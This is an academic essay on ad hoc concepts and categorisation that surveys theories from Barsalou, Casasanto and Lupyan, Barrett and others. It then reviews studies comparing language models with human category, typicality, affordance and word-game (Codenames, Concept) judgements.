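One could accept all this and still think that every use of a concept includes a fixed core of properties. In *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, Hernández-Conde (2017) explains that Casasanto and Lupyan reject the core by appealing to Wittgenstein's argument that no property is common to all games. But that argument is about the members of a category, while the core is supposed to be common to the uses of a concept. Someone could remember a family-resemblance pattern, in which members have the properties AB, BC, CD and DE, and consult it unchanged every time. Their concept would be stable even though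 no property is common to all its members.

The evidence for variation is better than the argument against a core. Barsalou found that typicality ratings were unstable. In a memory experiment by Barclay and colleagues (1974), people who had read about a man lifting a piano remembered the piano better from the hint "something heavy", and people who had read about a man tuning one remembered it better from a hint about its sound.

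Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Winawer and colleagues (2007) found that Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when the blues had different names. The advantage disappeared when they had to rehearse a string of digits at the same time, which kept them from silently naming the colours. So the effect seems to depend on whether people can use the colour words at that moment.

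*Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity* (Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek, 2026) describes a more recent experiment by Casasanto and colleagues that is harder to interpret. English speakers talk about a "long" night, while Greek speakers usually describe time as a quantity, as in a "big" night. When people estimated how long something had taken to grow, the English speakers were misled by the length of a line and the Greek speakers by how full a container became. After exposure to quantity metaphors, English speakers behaved like the Greek speakers, which shows that people can quickly change how they think about duration. But the original difference between the groups remained when a task interfered with silent speech, so the speakers seem to have brought a lasting habit to the experiment.

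### Two extensions of the argument

Connell and Lynott (2014) similarly argue in *Principles of representation* that nobody can represent the same concept twice, for three reasons. What people are perceiving directs their attention to particular senses, which changes what they think of. Language offers shortcuts that keep modifying what they represent. People also gain experience over time, which changes what they know about a thing. But experience can accumulate only if some underlying knowledge lasts, so the argument is more about how people represent things at a particular moment than about what they store.

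The neuroscientists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Earl Miller went further in a review first circulated in 2025 and published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2026. They argue that the brain starts by predicting which actions will meet the body's needs, and that these predictions are the category. On the traditional view, the brain first takes in a dog's features, then compares them with a stored prototype, and only then decides what to do. In an example from MIT's Picower Institute, someone in an unfamiliar neighbourhood constructs a category of dog to avoid being bitten, but on their own street constructs one for petting the neighbour's dog.

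Their evidence is mostly about the brain's wiring and rhythms. As many as 90% of the synapses in the visual cortex carry feedback rather than signals from the eyes. Slower brain waves, which carry information about goals, also constrain the faster waves that carry sensory detail. This is good evidence that the brain uses memory to interpret what it senses. It does not show that the memory is different each time, because a stored concept of a dog could send the same predictions back through the same connections.

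The dog example has a similar gap. Barrett and Miller count two categories, but someone who believes in stable concepts would count one category with two plans. Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (2026) describes a bruised apple that is much-needed food to a hungry person and a poor piece of fruit to someone who has eaten. Both people presumably still know that it is an apple. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa told the magazine that the role of the body's energy needs in shaping categories was "really important to pursue". That is a reasonable assessment, since the framework makes few predictions of its own about apples or dogs.

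### Barsalou's reply

Barrett sees her work as following from Barsalou's. In the Psychonomic Society's *Ad hoc concepts as a fundamental operating principle of the brain?*, she credits him with discovering that categories are momentary events, not stable structures. But Barsalou had used the term "ad hoc" only for unfamiliar categories that cut across kinds.

In his OECS entry, Barsalou answers that the new usage combines two phenomena. One is that people represent any category, even a familiar one like birds, differently from one situation to the next. He argued for this himself in the 1980s, using terms such as "context dependence" and "concept instability". The other is that people group dissimilar things to serve a goal. He thinks both are important but should have separate terms.

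The distinction is sound, because either phenomenon could occur without the other. The category of things to save from a fire would still combine dogs with necklaces even if everyone thought of it the same way every time, and birds would still have feathers and wings even if nobody ever thought of them the same way twice.

Casasanto and Lupyan can accept this because they claim that people use the same processes for both types of category. The evidence on typicality is also consistent with that claim.

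Barsalou and Barrett also disagree about how much stability there is. In an unsigned comment under Barrett's post, a writer who is evidently Barsalou agreed that the brain never constructs the same state twice, but was equally impressed by how stable it is, since people find it so hard to change their habits. Barrett replied that people may behave consistently because they arrange their surroundings to suit their predictions. She added that most experiments limit variation and so create the stability that researchers seem to find.

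Her point about surroundings is good and fits the finding that people's typicality ratings agree more when the researcher specifies a situation. But her point about experiments applies to both sides. A researcher who changes the sentence before each rating creates variation, just as one who holds everything constant creates stability.

### What has to persist

Philosophers use the name invariantism for the view that concepts are stable bodies of knowledge. One influential version comes from Edouard Machery, who defines a concept as the knowledge about something that people retrieve from long-term memory by default, whatever the context. Hernández-Conde summarises the two main arguments for invariantism:

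- **Learning.** If a person's concept of a dog changed with each use, nothing would connect what they learned about dogs yesterday with what they learn today.
- **Communication.** If a speaker and a listener did not share a stable concept, the listener could take "dog" to mean something else.

A related argument is that someone who knows that all dogs are mammals and that Rex is a dog can conclude that Rex is a mammal only if "dog" means the same thing in both statements.

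Casasanto and Lupyan answer that concepts seem stable because their uses overlap in features, though no feature is common to all of them, and that communication only has to be "good enough". This is convincing for conversation, since two people can arrange for someone to walk the dog even if one imagines a terrier and the other a labrador. It also works for short pieces of reasoning, because the context hardly changes between one premise and the next.

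It is less convincing for learning, because overlap between successive uses does not guarantee overlap between distant ones. In the pattern AB, BC, CD, DE, each pair overlaps with the next, but AB and DE have nothing in common. A concept could change in the same way over several years until its latest use had nothing to do with its first. That rarely seems to happen to the concept of a dog, which needs explaining. The word "dog" could help keep the concept stable, since people hear it on most of the relevant occasions, and so could the dogs themselves. But people must also remember what they have learned in connection with the word, and those connections persist.

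Casasanto and Lupyan accept that people store information, and their definition of a concept mentions it, but Hernández-Conde objects that they say too little about its form. He proposes distinguishing the stored concept from the instantiated concept, which a person constructs on a particular occasion. On his account, objects and concepts have positions in a space whose dimensions are properties, and a person stores only the position of each concept's prototype. Context then determines which concepts are relevant, how much weight each has, how important each dimension is, and how to measure distance.

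A tomato shows how this could work. Suppose one dimension is how much something has the botanical structure of a fruit and the other is how often people use it in savoury dishes, both from 0 to 1. The prototype of a fruit is at (1, 0), the prototype of a vegetable is at (0, 1), and a tomato is at (0.9, 0.9). Let the distance be the sum of the differences on the two dimensions, each multiplied by its weight:

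| Context | Weight on structure | Weight on savoury use | Distance to fruit | Distance to vegetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botany lesson | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

People classify the tomato as a fruit in the lesson and a vegetable in the kitchen, without any stored position changing. So even a complete reversal in classification is not evidence that they lack a stable concept.

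Mazzone and Lalumera (2010), in *Concepts*, had already argued that "stored or created" is a false dilemma. They think a concept has a stable, general core that acts as an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to return. The core draws in whatever other information suits the occasion. Contextualists have described how this happens but have not shown that there is no core. Barsalou similarly distinguishes a "simulator", a person's accumulated knowledge of a category, from the many different "simulations" it produces. The evidence from semantic dementia also fits a stored structure better than construction alone.

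### How linguists use the term

Linguists use "ad hoc" in at least two further ways. *Building Categories in Interaction* (2021), edited by Caterina Mauri, Ilaria Fiorentini and Eugenio Goria, is about categories that speakers create in conversation. The linguistic clues to these categories include lists, endings like "and stuff", placeholders such as "things" and approximators such as "sort of". This use is closer to Barsalou's than to Casasanto and Lupyan's, because it covers only some categories. But the clues show that the speaker has left a category open, and its members may still be alike. For example, "robins, pigeons and so on" has the same form as "sun cream, a hat and stuff", but it refers to birds.

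In relevance theory, a theory of how people work out what speakers mean, an ad hoc concept is an adjusted word meaning, as when someone uses "shark" for a lawyer rather than a fish. Carston (2021), in *Lexical pragmatics, ad hoc concepts and metaphor*, argues that such adjustments let speakers communicate far more concepts than their language encodes. Her account starts from stable encoded meanings, which Casasanto and Lupyan deny, so she and they use the term "ad hoc concept" in opposite theories.

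The special issue that Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek introduced in 2026 applies Casasanto and Lupyan's view to linguistic relativity, the idea that the language people speak affects how they think. Critics have often dismissed the evidence for this idea because the effects appear in some tasks and not in others. The editors reply that this objection assumes people have fixed underlying concepts. If they don't, temporary effects are to be expected.

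The studies give mixed support. Miller and colleagues trained German speakers for five days to associate patterns of vibration on the skin with either made-up words or musical tones. Afterwards, they were better at telling apart the patterns they had learned with words, but not those they had learned with tones. Two other studies did not find the predicted effects. Chinese–English bilinguals who learned smells with Chinese-sounding labels did no better than those who learned them without labels, and writing from right to left did not change where people placed the future on a diagram.

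The vibration result is evidence that language can shape perception, but the researchers tested people after days of practice, with no labels present. The result therefore shows a lasting effect of learning at least as much as construction on the spot. The editors also treat negative results as information about when language matters. This is sensible for a research programme, but it means that the results cannot count against the general claim that concepts are ad hoc. None of the studies they describe involved asking people to form a category that cuts across kinds to serve a goal.

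### What each side predicts

Both sides expect context to change typicality, and both can explain why some properties come to mind in every context, as the smell of a skunk did in Barsalou's 1982 experiment. An invariantist thinks the smell is part of the stored concept. Casasanto and Lupyan can reply that nearly every situation involving skunks cues it.

The two views should differ more in their predictions about learning. Researchers could teach people a new fact about an animal at a vet's surgery, then see whether they use it on a farm or in a story. If each person has one stored concept of the animal, the fact should be available almost wherever they think of it. If they have only scattered information that cues bring together, the fact should be harder to use the less the new setting resembles the surgery. People remember most things better where they learned them, so the experiment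 would also need to measure how much they forget unrelated facts from the same visit. If they forgot the unrelated facts more than the fact about the animal, that would favour a stored concept.

That experiment would not test ad hoc categories in Barsalou's sense at all. What a test of "ad hoc categorisation" measures depends on the definition behind it:

| Definition | What a test would measure |
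|---|---|
| Barsalou: a new category that cuts across kinds to serve a goal | Whether someone can work out which properties matter to the goal and find things that have them |
| Casasanto and Lupyan: any concept in use | How much the representation of a thing changes with context |
| Mauri and colleagues: a category that speakers build in conversation | Whether a listener can infer the category from a few examples |
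| Carston: an adjusted word meaning | Whether a listener can work out what a word means on this occasion |

A language model would almost automatically pass a test based on Casasanto and Lupyan's definition, because it represents "dog" with different numbers in different passages. Passing would be weak evidence that the model could decide what to save from a fire. A program that had memorised people's answers about fires could list the right things without constructing a category, so even a test based on Barsalou's definition is useful only if the category is new to the person or machine being tested.

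## Comparing language models with human category norms

Long before conversational language models, some psychologists doubted that a program could learn from text alone which things serve a goal. In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) tested this with unusual uses of ordinary objects. Their main target was latent semantic analysis (LSA), an early method of computing word vectors from the passages in which words occur. LSA represents a sentence by the average of its words' vectors and measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

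### Unusual uses of ordinary objects

Each of 18 scenarios described a person with a need. In one, Mike has to cover his face in a freezing wind but can't afford a scarf, so he buys a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski mask, depending on the version. Glenberg and Robertson chose the objects so that the workable and unworkable ones had the same LSA scores, and 24 students rated how sensible each version was from 1 to 7. The table shows averages over all the scenarios.

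| Object | Example | LSA similarity, sentence to situation | LSA similarity, object to need | Sensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but workable | Newspaper | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.6 |
| Unworkable | Matchbook | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| Usual | Ski mask | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.3 |

A second experiment used each object in both a workable and an unworkable way, in case the unworkable objects in the first were simply odder. Workable uses had an average rating of about 5.6 and unworkable uses about 2.1, while the LSA scores were again nearly equal (0.31 and 0.30).

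Glenberg and Robertson explained the ratings by affordances, which are the actions that an object makes possible for a particular body. A person can sit on a chair or stand on it to change a light bulb, but an elephant can't sit on it. They proposed that people imagine the object and check whether its affordances fit the goal. The students' ratings of how easily they could imagine each sentence correlated with their sensibility ratings at 0.90 or more in the first experiment. In the second, the correlation was 0.67 for workable uses and 0.88 for unworkable ones. These correlations are weaker support than they look, because the same students gave both ratings and may have made much the same judgement twice.

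The experiments show that people know something that LSA similarity leaves out. They do not show how often LSA would fail, because the design prevented it from distinguishing the sentences. Burgess (2000) disputed the conclusion in the same issue of the journal, in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models*. Burgess had helped develop HAL, a similar model that Glenberg and Robertson also rejected, although they had measured only LSA.

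Glenberg and Robertson had made a stronger claim, that vectors learned from text cannot even in principle capture the meaning of new situations. In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) retested this claim with the same 18 scenarios and three newer models. Their main measure was surprisal, −log₂ of the probability a model gives to a word, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Under GPT-3, which learned only from text, unworkable objects had significantly higher surprisal than workable ones. BERT and its successor RoBERTa showed no significant difference.

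The GPT-3 result is evidence against the claim about what is possible in principle. But GPT-3's surprisal explained only 13% of the variance in 123 students' ratings, compared with 34% for whether the use was workable. Surprisal is also an indirect measure, since a word can be unexpected simply because few people write about using the object that way.

### Words and goals

Lake and Murphy (2020) argued more broadly, in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, that a word gives access to a concept, which people have connected to things they can see, do and want. They said a theory of word meaning should explain, among other abilities, how people choose words on the basis of desires, goals or plans. For example, someone at dinner who wants to spread butter first has an idea of the thing they need and then finds the words "butter knife". The text models of the time had only relations between words,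 with no prior idea to express. Flight-booking programs did choose words to serve a goal, but they contained little knowledge of anything except flights.

Barsalou's account of planning follows the same order, from goal to concept to words. Lake and Murphy argue that the models had no goals of their own, and that the models' knowledge of words had too little to do with what things are for. Either claim could be true without the other, and only the second matters to whether a model can form an ad hoc category for someone else, just as a person can write a good packing list for a trip they will not take. Lake and Murphy's evidence for the second claim included photographs of animals sheltering under leaves, for which an image-recognition program typically ranked "umbrella" about 181st of 1,000 labels.

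### Quiz-show questions as ad hoc categories

In *Getting Situated*, Edinger and Goldstone (2022) compared models with people's answers for both taxonomic and ad hoc categories. For taxonomic categories, they used 56 of the 70 in a set of category norms from 300 people. For ad hoc categories, they used questions from Family Feud, an American game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to a survey. They kept 91 questions whose answers were mostly single words, shared a situation or function, and did not mostly belong to one familiar kind such as food. The questions included something a clown carries (balloons, pie, flowers, ball, horn) and something children often lose (teeth, toys, money, homework, gloves).

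Edinger and Goldstone also wrote a longer version of each prompt. In the longer clown prompt, a circus comes to town, pitches its tent and opens with an entertaining clown carrying something, with a blank for the missing word.

Edinger and Goldstone tested three sets of static word vectors, which give each word one fixed position, and three models of the BERT type, which learn by filling in missing words. Each model made up to 200 guesses per category, and they counted how many of the seven most popular human answers the guesses included. For the ad hoc categories, the static vectors found fewer than 0.5 of the seven on average. The BERT models found about 1.5 with the short prompts and 3 with the longer ones. Even for taxonomic categories, the best models found only about two of the seven in their first 20 guesses, compared with about one for ad hoc categories.

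These scores are poor and outdated, since the models date from 2020 or earlier, but the difference between the two types of model is still informative. A static model can represent a prompt only by combining the fixed vectors of its words, so a longer prompt adds "circus", "tent" and "town" to the mixture without indicating the answer's role in the sentence. BERT calculates a new vector for every position in the sentence, including the blank, and takes word order into account. The blank after "clown carrying" therefore gets a vector suited to things that a clown can carry.

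The improvement may not come entirely from the added situation. The short prompts began with the blank, as in "[blank] is something that a child often loses", while the longer ones had it where ordinary prose would have a noun. BERT learned from ordinary prose, so the wording alone could have helped. Edinger and Goldstone also wrote the longer prompts to fit the human answers, and may have hinted at some of them. They thought the longer prompts instead made it harder for BERT to match those answers, because a detailed situation rules out answers that fit the short prompt. For example, a mother who complains that her child is always losing something is more likely to mean homework than teeth.

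The BERT study did not include longer prompts for the taxonomic categories. In Barsalou's 1983 experiment, stories helped students find ad hoc categories but not taxonomic ones. Testing longer prompts on both kinds would have shown whether describing a situation helps BERT specifically with ad hoc categories or with any category.

The scoring also made the ad hoc task harder. People agree less about the members of ad hoc categories, so the seven most popular answers cover a smaller share of the reasonable ones, and a model can give a good answer that gets no credit. Even for familiar kinds, *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, found that models produced valid members that no participant had listed.

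The quiz-show questions are probably not ad hoc in Barsalou's sense. They meet his first condition, because teeth and homework have little in common except that children lose them. They may not meet his second, which is that most people do not usually think of the category. Any parent has probably thought about what children lose. *ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020), which presents a larger test built from the same game show, describes its questions as being about prototypical situations that people answer from experience. The show also needs questions with popular answers, which favours familiar topics.

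Most of the published examples do not involve a goal either. Children do not lose their gloves on purpose, and the things a clown carries go together because they appear in one scene. Hambric and colleagues would call the clown category thematic. The study is therefore good evidence that models of that period had trouble with categories that cut across kinds, but weak evidence about whether they could work out what a new goal requires.

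### Projecting words onto a scale

Static vectors can do better if the researcher compares them on one property at a time, because two words may be close together overall and still differ in the property that matters to a goal. *Semantic projection* (2018) describes a method that takes two words marking the ends of a scale, such as "small" and "big", and draws a line between their vectors. Any other word's position along this line is its score for size. If x is the word's vector and v is the vector for "small" minus the vector for "big", the score for smallness is x·v/|v|. The scores matched human judgements for a range of categories and properties.

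Semantic projection uses the same formula as the ideal model that Voorspoels and colleagues applied to typicality. They fitted the direction v to people's ratings, whereas semantic projection sets it beforehand from two ordinary words. That would allow a stricter test of Barsalou's theory, in which the researcher derives the scale from the goal and then checks whether typicality follows it.

A prompt from a student project at Dartmouth College, "a zoo animal you can bring on the plane", shows how this could work. Suppose the animal must be small and safe, and each word has only two numbers instead of several hundred. Let "big" be at (4, 0), "small" at (1, 4), "dangerous" at (0, 0) and "safe" at (4, 3). The direction for smallness is (−3, 4) and the direction for safety is (4, 3), both with a length of 5. A tortoise at (1, 3) scores (−3 + 12)/5 = 1.8 for smallness and (4 + 9)/5 = 2.6 for safety.

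| | Vector | Smallness | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | (1, 3) | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Viper | (−1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Giraffe | (3, 0) | −1.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Lion | (1, −1) | −1.4 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

The viper ranks first on smallness alone, but the tortoise ranks first when both scales count. Another goal would use other scales, which could reverse the order without changing the vectors.

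The sum ranks the animals but does not determine which ones belong in the category. A giraffe does not fit in a cabin however gentle it is, so size acts as a constraint in Barsalou's sense, but adding the scores lets a high safety score make up for the giraffe's size. The harder problem is that a person chose the scales. The method can apply a goal once somebody has decided that it requires small, safe animals, but Barsalou's unsolved question is how people decide that.

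Models may also learn some scales from text better than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory and motor features. If this carries over to goal-based categories, such a model should identify irreplaceable things more easily than things that are comfortable to sit on.

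*Predicting Ad Hoc Categories with Word Embeddings* (Dracheva, Jiang and Anderson, 2025) proposes having people answer prompts like the one about the plane, placing the answers in a space of features that people have judged, and comparing that space with a space of word vectors. The abstract gives no results. The prompts are new to most people because they combine a familiar category with a modifier, but the members of each category are all of one kind, so these categories, like Sôro's fruits to throw at people, do not fully cut across kinds.

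### Typicality in familiar categories

Researchers have done far more work on typicality in taxonomic categories, where early results were modest. In a 2019 study by Heyman and Heyman, rankings computed from Word2Vec, a common set of static vectors, had an average correlation of 0.29 with human rankings over 16 categories. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested models against Rosch's 1975 ratings of 565 items in ten categories. The best correlations were about 0.40, for large versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In a 2024 study of 27 categories, several models had slightly higher correlations.

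*From Tokens to Thoughts*, by Shani and colleagues, tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items from 34 categories used in the classic experiments. They measured typicality by the similarity between the vectors for an item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". They also grouped the items automatically by their vectors and compared these groups with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.55 in their best layers, and the tiny (by current standards) BERT reached 0.60. The layers that separated the categories best were worse at capturing typicality.

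Shani and colleagues also scored the groupings with a formula that rewards compact groups, and the models' groupings scored better than the human categories. They suggested that human categories are less compact because people need them for flexible reasoning. That may be true, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. The sorting program makes groups as compact as possible in the model's own space, so human categories would almost certainly look less compact there, whatever people use them for.

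Asking a model to rate typicality gives different results from measuring its vectors. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer as a 35-year-old living in a given country and rate the typicality of items in eight categories, such as animals, sports and vehicles, from 1 to 10. They compared its average ratings with how often people in that country had listed each item as a member of its category.

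| Language | Who listed the members | Estimated share of training data | Correlation with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 200 students | 2.9% | 0.74 |
| English | 246 adults | 28% | 0.69 |
| German | 20 people | 1.8% | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 284 students | 2.8% | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | Over 300 children | 2.3% | 0.17 |

Each language's share of the training data does not explain these differences, since French has the highest correlation but about a tenth as much data as English. The norms explain some of the differences, because the Portuguese norms came from children aged 3 to 12 and the model was answering as an adult. But the model's Portuguese ratings also correlated poorly with the adult norms from the other four countries (below 0.39 in each case), so the age difference cannot be the whole reason.

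The figure for English is about as high as one could expect from a single person. If two people's ratings correlate at r, one person's ratings should correlate with the average of a very large group at about √r. Yeh and Barsalou's review put r at 0.45 when people had no situation in mind, which gives 0.67. The comparison is rough because Gupta and colleagues used how often people listed an item instead of typicality ratings. It still suggests that the low correlations in *From Tokens to Thoughts* are due more to how Shani and colleagues read typicality from vectors than to the models being unable to judge it. A model's answer depends on all of its layers and on the instructions, not just on how close two words' vectors are.

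These studies and the Italian study test only taxonomic categories. *LECAT* (2026) comes a little closer to testing context by checking whether models treat "airplanes with strong engines are fast" differently from "red airplanes are fast", but airplanes are also a familiar kind. None of the studies asked a model which foods are the best examples of things to eat on a diet. Voorspoels and colleagues have already collected human typicality ratings for ad hoc categories, which could be compared with a model's answers.

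### Choosing an object for a goal

Tests of improvised tools come closer to goal-derived categories. In a 2023 study by Yiu and colleagues, people and models chose which of three objects could replace a missing tool, such as a compass for drawing a circle. The choices for that task included a round-bottomed teapot, which would work, and a ruler, which is only associated with the compass. Adults chose correctly 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, and GPT-4 75.9%.

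Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new tasks of this kind. Each offered one object that would work, two that were associated with the usual tool but would not work, and one irrelevant object. For example, the right choice for hammering a nail was a saucepan, and the associated objects were a screwdriver and a saw. A model that relied on word associations would therefore tend to choose wrongly. In a second experiment, some people and models chose from nine objects instead of four. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

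| | Four objects | Nine objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 |
| Guessing | 25 | 11 |

When Gjerde and colleagues told GPT-4o to evaluate each of the four objects before choosing, it scored 86.0%, which was not significantly different from people's score. The models' written reasons help explain why GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 rejected a swimming cap for carrying water because the cap keeps water out, whereas GPT-4o recognised that an upturned cap would also keep water in. Neither model chose a ruler for cutting a cucumber into cubes, though 80% of people did. Gjerde and colleagues suggested that this knowledge may be hard to acquire without handling such objects.

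These results are much better than those from 2022, and they are strong evidence against the view that models learn only which words go together. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were leading models in 2024, so the models of late 2026 can probably do better.

The tasks test one part of forming an ad hoc category, the testing half of Barsalou's generate-and-test procedure. To choose the saucepan, the models had to judge that it belongs among things that can drive in a nail, but they did not have to think of it or decide how good an example it was. They also knew that the usual tool is a hammer, whose hardness, weight and flat end are strong hints about the properties that matter. Someone deciding what to save from a fire has no standard tool to use as a hint.

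## Tests in which a model must form its own grouping

In the tests of improvised tools, the experimenters chose the category, and a model only had to pick out a member. Other tests require the model to form the grouping itself. The closest to Barsalou's idea is a word game in which a player has to invent a grouping that fits the words on the table.

### Codenames

Codenames is a board game for two teams and 25 word cards. Nine words belong to the team that goes first, eight to the other team and seven to nobody. The last is the "assassin". One player on each team, the spymaster, knows which words are which. The spymaster gives a one-word clue and says how many words it covers, and a teammate tries to pick them. A wrong pick ends the turn, and picking the assassin loses the game. Otherwise the first team to uncover all its words wins.

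Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025), in *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, had the same language model play both members of the team that went first. The opponent was a program that uncovered a fixed number of its own words each turn, normally one, and never made a mistake. The researchers made 130 boards, ten for each of thirteen conditions, which varied the opponent's speed, the number of assassins, and the type of words, such as rare or common and concrete or abstract. Since the boards were new combinations of words, a model could not have memorised good clues for them.

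The main score is the percentage of the 130 boards that a model won. o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, scored highest at 49.2%, or 64 boards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 61, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-r1 won 59 each, so the order at the top depends on a few games. Llama 3.1 8B won the fewest of the fourteen models, with 19.

For two of the conditions, Hakimov and colleagues drew the words from 45 familiar categories, such as birds, kitchen utensils and military titles. On some boards, the model's team had all the words from several categories. On others, each category's words were split among the team, the opponent, the neutral words and the assassin. The table gives the percentage of completed games won by the seven models they compared in detail. The means are unweighted averages over those models.

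| Condition | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole categories on the team | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Categories scattered | 0 | 16 | 29 |
| Ordinary words, opponent uncovers none | 57 | 73 | 80 |
| Ordinary words, opponent uncovers one per turn | 11 | 37 | 80 |
| Ordinary words, opponent uncovers two per turn | 0 | 3 | 22 |

In Codenames, when a team owns all the fish on the board, "fish" is a good clue because the category already has a name. But if the team owns salmon and coal, while carp belongs to the opponent and propane is the assassin, "fish" could lead teammates to carp and "fuel" could lead them to propane. "Smoke" might work, because people smoke salmon and coal gives off smoke. The spymaster has to find a grouping that cuts across the obvious categories and that probably nobody has needed before, which meets both parts of Barsalou's definition.

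In Codenames, unlike in a fire, the goal does not determine which properties matter. The goal is always to win, and players can use any link between words, including a pun or a film title. "Smoke" links "salmon" and "coal" because people smoke salmon and coal produces smoke, so the two words share an association more than a property. The game tests whether a player can find an unfamiliar grouping, but it gives little evidence of whether the player can work out what a goal requires.

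### How far to trust the Codenames scores

The drop from 100% to 16% overstates how much scattering the categories hurts performance, because boards with whole categories are much easier than a normal game. The fairer comparison is with games that used ordinary words and the same opponent, where the average was 37%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1, scattered categories were no harder than ordinary words.

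With only ten boards in each condition, the individual figures are also very imprecise. Two wins out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and ten out of ten with any rate above about 69%. The difference between whole and scattered categories is therefore real, but the ranking of models on the scattered boards is almost meaningless. DeepSeek-r1 scored highest there, at 29%, because it won two of the seven games it completed, while o3-mini completed all ten, won two and scored 20%.

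The opponent's speed determines how many words the model's team must find per turn. An opponent that uncovers one word per turn finishes its eight words in eight turns, so the team has eight turns to find nine words. If the team found only one word per turn, it would always lose by one turn, but a team that made no mistakes would need only one clue that covered two words. Against an opponent that uncovers two words per turn, the team has four turns and must average 2.25 words. DeepSeek-r1 averaged 2.2 and the others between 1.5 and 1.9, which is enough to explain why only DeepSeek-r1 won any of those games. The number of its own words a team finds per clue would measure grouping more directly than the win rate does.

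Speed explains only part of the models' losses. When the opponent never uncovered anything, the models could have taken as many turns as they liked, but they still lost between a fifth and two fifths of their games through wrong picks. Some models also took reckless risks. On one board with five assassins, o3-mini gave a clue meant to cover nine words, and lost.

Hakimov and colleagues ended a game as soon as either player broke the rules for formatting an answer. DeepSeek-r1 therefore ranked below o3-mini overall, although it won more of the games it finished (53% against 49%). Most of its abandoned games ended because it left out a required label such as "GUESS:", an error unrelated to categorization. Other rule violations are more informative. Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, lost 30 games by guessing the clue itself, which was not on the board.

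*Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, 2024) mostly avoided this problem by letting a model try again up to ten times after an invalid answer. No spymaster used up its ten attempts, and guessers did so only a handful of times. The same problem appeared in a contest at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, where entrants' programs played 6,482 games of Codenames. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the organisers' report, concludes that the Codenames rankings mixed strategic skill with the ability to follow the rules.

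Another difficulty is that the same model played both spymaster and guesser. When a team fails, the win rate doesn't show whether the spymaster found a poor grouping or the guesser misread a good one. A team can also succeed with clues that nobody else would understand. Stephenson and colleagues describe earlier programs based on word vectors that played perfectly with a copy of themselves but did much worse with a different partner. They found that language models' performance dropped far less when they changed partners. That is good evidence that the models' clues rely on more widely shared links, though the best test would be a human teammate.

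Hakimov and colleagues did not have people play the 130 boards, so nobody knows how often two people would beat the scripted opponent on the scattered boards, and 16% could be far below human performance or close to it. They expected people to find rare words harder, but most of the models did better with rare words than with common ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what leading models can do in late 2026.

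### Concept

The board game Concept has a human baseline. One player chooses a word or phrase and hints at it by marking some of 118 pictured clues, such as "metal" or "building". The other players try to guess it. The clue-giver uses marker colours to group the clues. For example, green markers on "building" and "metal" and red markers on "flag", "blue", "white" and "red" mean a metal building in a country with a blue, white and red flag, which is the Eiffel Tower.

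Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Do You Get the Hint?*, collected about a hundred online games in each of four languages, with roughly a thousand rounds per language. They asked seven models to guess the answers from the human players' clues. In English, people found the answer in 92% of rounds. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, found it in 35%, or 39% excluding incomplete rounds. In French, Dutch and Spanish, people succeeded about 94% of the time, and no model passed 34%.

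The gap is real but smaller than these figures suggest. The models had ten guesses. People could continue until they gave up, and they found only 63% of the answers within ten guesses. Several people could guess in the same round, and the clue-giver could see their mistakes and adjust the clues. Six of the seven models also had to answer within ten tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room to reason first. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, could reason for up to 1,000 tokens but sometimes ran out before it gave an answer.

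Gevers and Daelemans also tried showing the clues step by step, as in the original game. They expected this to help, but scores fell to between 21% and 31%. They inferred that the models could not follow the clue-giver's intentions or correct a wrong first idea. The transcripts support the second inference, since models often repeated guesses that the prompt had listed as wrong. But some of the drop probably came from a limit on guesses. At each step, a model got only as many guesses as people had made, so it could succeed only by being at least as quick as they were.

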